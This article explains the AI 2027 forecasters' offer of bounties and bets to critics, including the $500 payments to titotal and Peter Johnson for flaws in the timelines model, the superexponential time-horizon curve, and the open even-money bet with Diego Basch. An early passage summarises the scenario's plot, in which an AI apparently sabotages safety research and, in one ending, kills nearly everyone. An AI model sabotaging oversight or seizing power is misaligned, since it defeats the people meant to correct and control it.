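# The AI 2027 authors' offer of bets and bounties to their critics

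## What the authors offered and on what terms

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence could overtake human beings within about three years. The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it online on 3 April 2025, together with its research on timelines, computing power, security and the goals AI systems might develop. The team offered cash to anyone who found a mistake, changed the authors' minds or wrote a good rival scenario, and invited anyone who disputed a forecast to bet against it.

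### The scenario and its authors

*AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI that proved accurate enough to make him well known. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialized in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts in livelier prose. Jonas Vollmer, who runs the project's operations, gave feedback but is not an author.

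*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and useful by 2026. Early in 2027 they come close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals a copy of the AI. From then on AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has a system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Most arguments about the scenario are about this year of accelerating progress, the "intelligence explosion."

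Lifland described the rest of the plot to Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A committee of government officials and company representatives learns that the AI may be sabotaging safety research, and votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design and gets lucky.

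Kokotajlo warned in his launch post, *AI 2027*, that the forecast is less certain after the end of 2026. Progress from a good AI programmer to an AI that is superhuman at everything, which takes up 2027 in the story, might be about five times faster or slower.

### Why the title is a poor guide for bettors

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, were later. They have explained this in a note on the front page since 22 November 2025. In the scenario's first footnote, which a commenter quoted under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they write that the story "depicts something like our mode".

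The authors differed on how much later than the scenario they expected the intelligence explosion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028, up from 2027 when the project began. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Lifland was more exact when a critic complained, in *Comments on AI 2027*, that the authors had named their forecast after a year they did not believe in. He replied that every author gave at least about a 20% chance to superhuman coders by 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. The team had picked 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started. When his median moved later, they kept the date, partly because rewriting would have been a lot of work and partly because 2027 still seemed about as defensible as 2028. Lifland conceded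 that perhaps they should have changed it.

A gap between mode and median is normal when things can go wrong in many ways and each delay can be long. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post the AI Futures Project published a few weeks after the launch, gives an example. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, none of them belongs in a story built from likely events. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

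The authors' own forecasts put the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 below 50%. If a sceptic offers to bet against that arrival at even money, the authors would also prefer the sceptic's side, so the two have no disagreement to bet on at those odds.

### What a superhuman coder is

Most of these dates refer to one milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, call an AI a superhuman coder if it can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Nikola Jurkovic helped with this forecast but did not write the scenario. Their full definition puts numbers on "faster" and "cheaper":

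- With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- Each agent finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

So a company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents on a twentieth of its computers, and a job that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent about one hour. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, so an AI that types very fast and then spends days fixing its mistakes does not qualify. The agents must be able to do work in any of the human researchers' fields. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

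This is a high bar. An AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer, but at the same speed or at great expense, doesn't meet it. The forecast is about when a company has a system that meets the bar internally, which could be months before anyone else knows, so a bet on it would be hard to judge.

Lifland's overall median for this milestone in April 2025 was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a combined estimate of 2033. The headline chart excludes scenarios with a large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. A bet that names only a date doesn't exclude them, so if a government halted AI development next year, the sceptic would win without having been right about the technology.

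### The four parts of the offer

The terms appear on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, under the name "bets and bounties":

- $100 to anyone who finds an error in the team's work.
- At least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, such that they would have written the scenario substantially differently.
- A bet for anyone who disagrees about a forecast, with no stakes or odds fixed in advance.
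- $2,500 to anyone who writes a high-quality alternative scenario.

The team set a demanding standard for "high-quality", naming three earlier works that would have met it: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Alexander says L Rudolf L and Josh C, who wrote the last two, had tried something like AI 2027 before the team did.

The stated purpose was to get people to "debate and counter this scenario", and the amounts fit that purpose. By far the largest sum goes to someone who writes a complete alternative scenario, which can contradict AI 2027 throughout without correcting any part of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they want written alternatives because, once both sides have made concrete predictions, people can check years later who was right.

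The four lines on the About page are a summary, with a link to more information. A reader of the summary cannot tell who may claim (the team thanks many people for reviewing drafts, and some of them might well have spotted errors), who rules on a disputed claim, whether someone who finds five errors gets $500, whether the total is limited, or when the offer ends. It is also unclear whether every scenario that is good enough earns $2,500. The About page seems to offer that, but on the front page the team says it is planning "thousands in prizes" for the *best* alternative scenarios, which sounds more like a contest.

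The offer was still on the About page in March 2026. In September 2026 the front page still mentioned prizes and linked to the bets and bounties. That is decent evidence that the team had not withdrawn the offer, though the link could easily have stayed up after the team was no longer willing to pay.

### Where one offer stops and the next begins

If the scenario credits a number to a report that gives a different number, that is clearly an error, and the summary doesn't require errors to be important. Four days after publication, Lifland and Jurkovic corrected a small mistake of their own by changing the top of one of Lifland's ranges from 2050 to "later than 2050". The correction probably changed no one's view of AI, but a reader who had caught the mistake first would have had a fair claim to $100.

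Bugs in the code are also errors, and they can matter much more. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that their program had overstated how much AI would speed up AI research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their worked example, the code put progress at the halfway point at 3.06 times normal speed instead of 1.87. The bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

Whether a nine-month shift also earns the $250 depends on how "substantially" is read, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Kokotajlo's median slipped by about a year while the team was writing, and the story stayed in 2027. A critic could answer that it stayed there because rewriting it would have been so much work, and that the same shift at the outset would have produced a different scenario. Only the team can say what it would have written, so the people who pay more or less have to be the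 judges of this part of the offer. The one award on record is also close to the borderline. The team gave the pseudonymous critic titotal $500 for pointing out "some bugs and mistakes", as it wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

A doubtful parameter is different from a factual error. Part of the timelines forecast extends a trend in AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every few months, and Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. A critic may think 45% is far too high, but Lifland presents it as a judgment rather than a statement of fact.

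The two forecasters also disagree with each other by much more than that. Lifland's central guess for the time horizon an AI must reach to be a superhuman coder was 10 years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. This suggests that a doubtful parameter does not by itself count as an error for the bounty.

So a critic who objects to a parameter has to use the $250 offer, which requires both persuading the team and changing the result. An objection can easily do the first without the second. *Comments on AI 2027* called the forecast's assumptions about growth in computing power and algorithms after 2028 implausible. Lifland answered that this "seems plausible", that the numbers were his quick guesses, and that changing them would not affect the mode or the median much. The critic may have been entirely right and still have had no obvious claim to payment.

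Simply thinking that the scenario moves too fast does not earn a bounty, especially since the authors had already said that their medians were later than the scenario's dates. A reader who holds that view can develop it into an argument, write an alternative scenario and try for the $2,500, or bet instead.

### Proposing a bet and reading the odds

A critic could propose a bet through an online form or by tagging a member of the team on Twitter. Within weeks the AI Futures Project had received many proposals and confirmed two bets, one with Diego Basch on superhuman coders by the end of 2028 and one with Jan Kulveit on the scenario's overall accuracy. Most of the other proposals were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The team said it could make that bet only so many times before it got boring. A better reason to decline repeats is that ten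 bets on one event amount to a single bet ten times the size.

The team wanted more conditional bets, such as "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 - 2028, X will happen". Bettors usually call off such a bet if the condition fails, so two people who disagree completely about dates can still test a disagreement about how the explosion would affect, say, unemployment or relations with China.

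The odds of a bet imply a probability. Someone who stakes an amount *a* to win an amount *b* gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*. The bet breaks even on average when *p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, which gives

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A bettor's break-even probability is their stake divided by the total staked by both sides. Anyone who thinks their chance of winning is higher than that should expect to profit. Staking $100 to win $100 breaks even at 50%. *Growth bet* (2026) sets out a wager with unequal stakes on whether real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The first side breaks even at 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%, and the second at 80%.

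The same arithmetic can produce a workable bet for the sceptic who wanted to bet against 2027. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year, and Lifland thinks there is a 20% chance. At even money, both would want to bet against it. But if the sceptic stakes $90 against Lifland's $10, Lifland breaks even if the chance of superhuman coders is 10%, and at his own estimate of 20% he expects to make $10. The sceptic needs a 90% chance of winning to break even, believes the chance is 95%, and expects to make $5.

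The formula doesn't account for how long the money is tied up or what it will be worth when the bet is settled. The second omission hurts those betting on an intelligence explosion more than those betting against it, because they get paid only if one happens, and $100 may not matter very much by then. They therefore have good reason to hold out for better odds than the formula suggests.

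## The $500 bounty to titotal and the other claims

The team has paid at least two critics, both of whom criticized the same part of the timelines forecast. They are titotal, a computational physicist, and Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345. The team announced titotal's award in June 2025. In December, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported that the team had paid each of them $500.

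titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. But the scenario kept spreading, so titotal read the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines forecast and wrote a critique almost as long as the forecast itself. Lifland checked it for factual errors before it came out.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 15-minute time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (at an 80% success rate) and assumed the next doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and 10% to growth that slows down.

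The superexponential curve was titotal's main target. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on, so the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The 45 months start in April 2025, so the formula implies that AI could do tasks of any length by January 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, because the formula has no meaning after the curve reaches infinity.

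That is not fatal by itself. The forecast only needs the curve as far as the superhuman coder, and titotal granted that someone could defend it as an approximation over a short period. But the curve also brings everything before the infinity much closer. Lifland's 10-year threshold for a superhuman coder is about 20,000 working hours, a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings take 73 months. If each is 10% shorter than the last, they take 37. (Both figures leave out the further speedup from AI helping with research, and the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap.)

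So the choice of curve halves the wait. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, though Lifland added uncertainty about it in a May 2025 update. With 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and with 20%, after 22.5 months.

METR's 11 data points are too few to settle the matter. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit them, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited its own blog. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts that another reader had already tried the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange the curve was.

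### The three mistakes

Lifland, writing for himself and Kokotajlo, announced the $500 bounty in a comment on the critique. He wrote that it was "in accordance with our bounties program" and listed three mistakes that titotal had pointed out.

The most visible was a graph the team had put on the scenario's website and on Twitter, which showed AI's time horizon curving upwards to reach the superhuman coder in March 2027. The graph was a separate, simplified curve that readers could easily mistake for the model's output. In it, each doubling was assumed to be 15% easier, not 10%. Lifland compared it with the simulation runs that did reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't typical of them. This mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI models landing on the curve as early evidence for their forecast.

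The AI Futures Project later found a bug in the graph as well, and argued that using the graph had understated the team's case. The graph rose faster in 2025 than the real model did, so the same new AI systems would have looked further ahead of schedule if compared with the real model. That seems right, but being ahead of schedule in 2025 is mostly evidence that doublings are quick. It is only weak evidence about whether they keep getting quicker, which was the disputed part, and the team accepted this too.

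Lifland also dropped an argument for superexponential growth that actually counted against it. The forecast had cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. If a company releases two models a year apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second after one month, it finished them 18 months apart, so progress inside the company was slower than the release dates suggest.

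The last mistake concerned RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, such as writing scripts to train models, on which METR had scored both AI systems and human experts. The forecast's second, more complicated method involved guessing when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, and then how long the remaining steps to a superhuman coder would take. titotal showed that these guesses did not fit the time-horizon trend. Lifland's central guesses had AI matching the best humans after about 1.8 years, when its time horizon would be 2.5 hours and doubling every three months. Running that backwards at a constant rate gives a time horizon of about one minute in early 2025, when METR had measured 15 minutes.

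Part of the gap arose because the second method defined task length by how long top experts take. The team thought correcting for this would raise the curve perhaps fivefold, which still leaves a large gap. Lifland agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, and the team left it out of the next one.

Lifland did not break down the $500. At the published rates, it matches five errors at $100 each or two changes of mind at the minimum rate, while three errors would come to $300. He described the payment as a way to show appreciation, so the team probably picked a round number.

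### What they still disagreed about

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted these mistakes but not titotal's verdict that the model was bad. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support, or a good match with existing data, before anyone based life decisions on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that theirs was still the best timelines forecast available and challenged others to make a better one. titotal declined, expecting any alternative to be shaky too, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

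Lifland gave a fuller answer in December, saying that people can't avoid the question. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it won't upend legal careers soon. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't help much either, because it could mean giving human-level AI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years or taking seriously the people at AI companies who expect it within a few years, and these views lead to very different plans.

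This is a good argument for putting numbers on one's beliefs, but a weaker one for this particular model, because so many of its numbers came from the forecasters' intuition. One commenter thought that in such a case you "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland conceded that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He was reluctant to add a prominent disclaimer because he worried that some readers would then dismiss the work as useless, but the team added one in December.

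They also still disagreed about the superexponential curve. titotal thanked the team for rewarding deep critique, put off most of the other points until Lifland had written up his new model, and raised a further objection. Late in the curve, AI takes about five weeks to go from tasks that require 1,000 years of work to tasks that require 10,000. titotal asked what could cause this, since five weeks is too short to add much computing power, data or staff, and the model already accounts separately for AI's help with research. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish one of the thousand-year tasks.

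The AI Futures Project gave two reasons for expecting such a curve. The first is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. Doublings that each take the same time never reach infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project has little new to learn for a two-thousand-year one. Lifland now thinks 45% was too low.

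These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but we can't infer from them when it will. Lifland's intuition, from his experience of coding, is that substantial acceleration starts with tasks that take weeks to months. On the original curve, doublings already take less than half as long as at the start by the time AI can do a 40-hour task. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. So by his own estimates the curve bent too early, though it may also have bent too little later.

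### Whether titotal changed the team's mind

titotal's most consequential finding was not on Lifland's list. The model has a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, set at about 1.1 for early 2025. titotal projected it back to 2022 and got roughly 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. In June, Lifland had not looked closely at this part of the critique and thought the speedups seemed reasonable. But the odd result came from the bug that turned out to have moved the model's median by about nine months. A commenter in the same discussion suggested roughly the right fix, which was to hold human progress steady and let only AI's contribution grow exponentially.

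Lifland first wrote that titotal's points would not move the team's overall median significantly, but later crossed this out and added that the resulting changes plausibly would. So the team settled on $500 before it knew how much the critique mattered. There is no sign that it later raised the award.

According to the December response, the team addressed the points from titotal and Johnson and made a few smaller improvements of its own. These changes moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

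A 27-month shift seems like a change of mind, but the $250 offer also required a substantially different scenario. Kokotajlo gave a fairly clear test for this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters post, when he said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the timelines model had persuaded them that 2027 was not plausible. A 30% chance is still plausible, and the time-horizon model was a late addition that influenced the authors less than the RE-Bench method did. Lifland's overall median was already 2030, later than even the corrected model's.

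On a strict reading, titotal probably did not meet the test, and the $500 looks more like generous payment for finding errors. The critique still affected how the team built its next model, which starts its simulation in 2012 so that anyone can check it against the past. The new model kept the superexponential curve, with each doubling about 8% easier than the last. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows the authors' median forecasts moving later during 2025, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moving earlier again in the first months of 2026.

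### Johnson and the sloth with an abacus

Johnson found the weakness in the superexponential curve within weeks of the launch, before titotal did. When he reran the model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. He joked that by this logic even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to human-level AI within a few years.

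This happens because the curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon. Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which would take another 13 years with exponential growth. On the superexponential curve, the wait for a 10-year time horizon increases from 37 months to 45.

Lifland at first defended the results, pointing out that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the time horizon started very low. Kokotajlo and colleagues publicly conceded that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. But they said that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because neither the data nor the arguments for acceleration would hold at that level.

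In December the team explained how to change the starting point properly. Doubling time should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a weaker AI should start with slower doublings. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes, the one before it took 5 months, the one before that about 5.6, and so on. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the curve then takes about 160 years to reach infinity, which resolves the problem with the sloth example.

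It does not address Johnson's other complaint, about disclosure. He thought an assumption with so much influence on the result belonged at the front of the forecast, but the team had left it in a table. The team agreed that it should be clearer about this. Lifland and Johnson discussed it on a call, and the May update included an analysis of how much the superexponential assumption matters.

Johnson may well have changed the model more than titotal did. Fixing the bug that titotal exposed accounts for nine of the 27 months. The team attributes only a small part of the total to its own ideas, so much of the rest is presumably due to Johnson. However, the effects of separate fixes can't just be added together, and titotal's feedback also had indirect effects. The team has not explained how it arrived at $500 for Johnson either.

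### Claims with no known payment

There is no public record of any other payment under the program, whether $100, $250 or $2,500, but this is only weak evidence that none was made. Johnson's payment became public through a single sentence in a long post about someone else's critique, and the team could easily have sent a few people $100 without mentioning it.

Some published complaints look like candidates for the $100. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused AI 2027 of repeatedly misrepresenting the papers it cites. In the critic's example, AI 2027 says that "self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes" and links to a paper on training an AI by breaking hard problems into easier ones. That paper tests its method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and explicitly leaves real-world tasks for later.

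The critic seems to be right about that sentence, since solving five toy problems does not amount to success at general intelligence. A commenter read the link more charitably, as pointing only to an early form of a technique that works much better by 2027. One bad link also doesn't establish a pattern. It is not publicly known whether the critic claimed the bounty or whether the team replied.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a list of objections posted on LessWrong, includes a smaller but clearer error. In late July 2027, the scenario has gamers enjoying polished video games that took a month to make with an AI model released less than a month earlier. Most of the list is about judgment calls, such as how much AI would speed up a company's research, but these dates contradict each other. The post drew detailed replies, none of which mentioned a bounty.

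There is even less record of the $2,500 prize. Within weeks of the launch, a writer called Yitzi published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team welcomed the story ("Okay, now we're talking") and agreed that it could happen, but did not mention a prize.

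titotal wrote an alternative scenario as well, called *Slopworld*. In December the AI Futures Project praised it as a response to "our contest" and recommended it to readers, while remarking that titotal doesn't stand behind it as a forecast. Nothing in the published terms requires that, though a story its own author disclaims is less useful for checking later who was right. The team wrote that it "ran" the contest, in the past tense, without naming a winner.

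## The bet with Diego Basch on superhuman coders by the end of 2028

Diego Basch has bet the team $100, at even money, that AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Basch is a software engineer who founded IndexTank, a search company that LinkedIn bought in 2011. The judge will be Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of Vercel, which hosts websites and sells an AI tool for building them.

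The known terms come from three sentences in the blog post where Kokotajlo and colleagues announced their first two bets. The original exchange between Basch and the team has not been found, so it is unclear who proposed the date and the equal stakes. As of December 2026, the bet is still open, and no concession or payment has been reported. Basch cannot win before the deadline, but the team can win as soon as the milestone is reached.

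At equal stakes the break-even probability is 50%, so the bet is easy to compare with the team's forecasts. A forecaster should expect to make money on the team's side only if their median date for the milestone is before the end of 2028.

### When the team's own forecasts favoured Basch

By this test, Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed sides twice since the launch, and Lifland's favoured Basch until November 2026.

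| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Who should want the team's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | About the start of 2028 | 2030 | Kokotajlo |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Neither |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Both |

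The milestones differ because the team changed what it forecasts. An Automated Coder is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher can also decide which experiments to run, and the team expects it to arrive later than the Automated Coder.

Lifland has since said that in April 2025 his model's median was December 2028, the month of Basch's deadline. The bet was therefore almost exactly fair by the model's median but a poor one by Lifland's own forecast, which he had pushed back to 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes, as it did.

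Both forecasters then pushed back their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model, and to 2035 in November. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030 over the same months.

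In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. The change came less from new evidence about AI than from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Lifland now gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032. A straight line between those points gives about 22% by the end of 2028. At that probability, someone on the team's side of the bet would lose $56 on average.

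Several newspapers made this change look larger than it was. They compared the year the team had thought most likely in April 2025 with the date the new model produces when every parameter is set to its median. Neither date is the median forecast, which is what matters for an even-money bet.

The forecasts began to shorten again within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the two forecasters expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate.

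The scenario's timeline gives another way to estimate the team's chances. AI 2027 has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, and Basch's deadline is 45 months after publication. The team therefore wins if progress averages more than about 51% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured a pace of roughly 65%, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so the early pace may overstate the team's chances.

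Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried a method that relies less on time horizons. They estimated "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

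log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found it was between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But if 1.2 were right, the same calculation would give 33 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive more than four months after Basch's deadline.

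### The November 2026 forecast

Three months later, the team shortened its forecasts much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

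All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, all before Basch's deadline. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their forecast has moved a long way in three months, and it could move back.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team has gone somewhat too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. But he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. So he too would probably prefer the team's side of the bet at even odds.

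Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. His main objection is that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. This does not help Basch much, because he can lose the bet even if that never happens. Tadepalli's other argument is more relevant to the bet. He argues that extra computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI may be contributing less than the team inferred.

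A deliberate slowdown may now be Basch's best chance of winning, since the known terms make no exception for one. If there is an 80% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, a 37.5% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the deadline would lower the overall chance to 50%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if that happens, they may well owe Basch $100.

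### What Rauch may have to decide

The team bet on the superhuman coder, but its recent forecasts are for a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a member of the team called this "a somewhat weaker milestone" than the superhuman coder and said the team was switching because it seemed more appropriate.

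An Automated Coder could fall far short of a superhuman coder. Suppose a company's engineers can do 100 units of coding a month without AI, the AI can do 1,500 without the engineers, and together they can do 2,000. The company would rather keep both, but if it had to choose, it would give up the engineers, so it has an Automated Coder. The superhuman coder's requirements for the number and speed of agents imply at least 900 times the staff's raw coding capacity (30 × 30).

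FutureSearch's forecasters thought the last stretch before superhuman coders might be especially slow. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they wrote that an AI could do well under controlled conditions on tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours and 500 lines of code, and still be very far from doing every coding task in AI research at 30 times the best engineer's speed and at a reasonable cost. They also pointed out that METR's tasks compare AI with competent programmers rather than the best engineer at a leading company, who is the standard for the milestone.

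The strict reading seems fairer to Basch. When he made the bet, "our superhuman coder milestone" had a published numerical definition, and he should not lose because the team later found an easier milestone more useful. But Rauch can't easily apply that definition, because AI companies don't normally publish how many agents they could run on 5% of their computers or how those agents compare with their best engineer. Rauch may have to rely on less precise evidence, such as whether the leading companies still need people to write code, which fits the definition of the Automated Coder better.

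If AI takes over coding early in 2027 and progress keeps accelerating, the choice of reading probably won't matter, because AI will have passed both milestones well before the deadline. It matters most if an Automated Coder arrives in the second half of 2028. Kokotajlo's April 2026 median was only about six months before the deadline, so on a strict reading his own forecast at the time might have implied that he would lose the bet. A superhuman AI researcher would not automatically settle the question either, since the team defines that milestone by whether a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones, without fixing their number, speed or cost.

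### Why few bets followed

No third bet has become public since the team announced the ones with Basch and Jan Kulveit, and the team has not published a list of the offers it turned down. Most of its "pile of offers" concerned the same event, an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, so accepting them all would have been risky.

If the team has a 60% chance of winning each of ten even-money $100 bets, its expected profit is $200, whether or not the bets depend on the same event. If all ten depend on one event, the team has a 40% chance of losing $1,000. If they are independent, it has only about a 17% chance of losing any money overall.

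The team was already defending a claim that would have suited an independent bet, since public concern about AI could stay low with or without an intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, only 4% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated public discontent. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by the number, noting that only 1% had named climate change the month before. Neither side seems to have bet on it.

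A conditional bet can also test disagreements about what happens after AI takes over coding. The blogger Steve Newman objected that AI 2027 squeezes about a century of ordinary research into roughly a year. The parts of a process that can't go faster limit how much the whole can speed up, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If 1% of that century's work can't go faster, it takes a year by itself, however quickly AI does the rest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best human researchers leaves no tasks that only people can do, but agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be very important.

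A sceptic who shares Newman's view could offer Lifland the following bet. If an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, Lifland wins if superintelligence follows within three years, and the sceptic wins if it does not. If no Automated Coder arrives in time, both keep their money. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder at 60%. Suppose the sceptic puts it at 20%, and Lifland stakes $40 against the sceptic's $60. If the condition is met, their expected profits are:

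- Lifland: 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20
- The sceptic: 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 = $20

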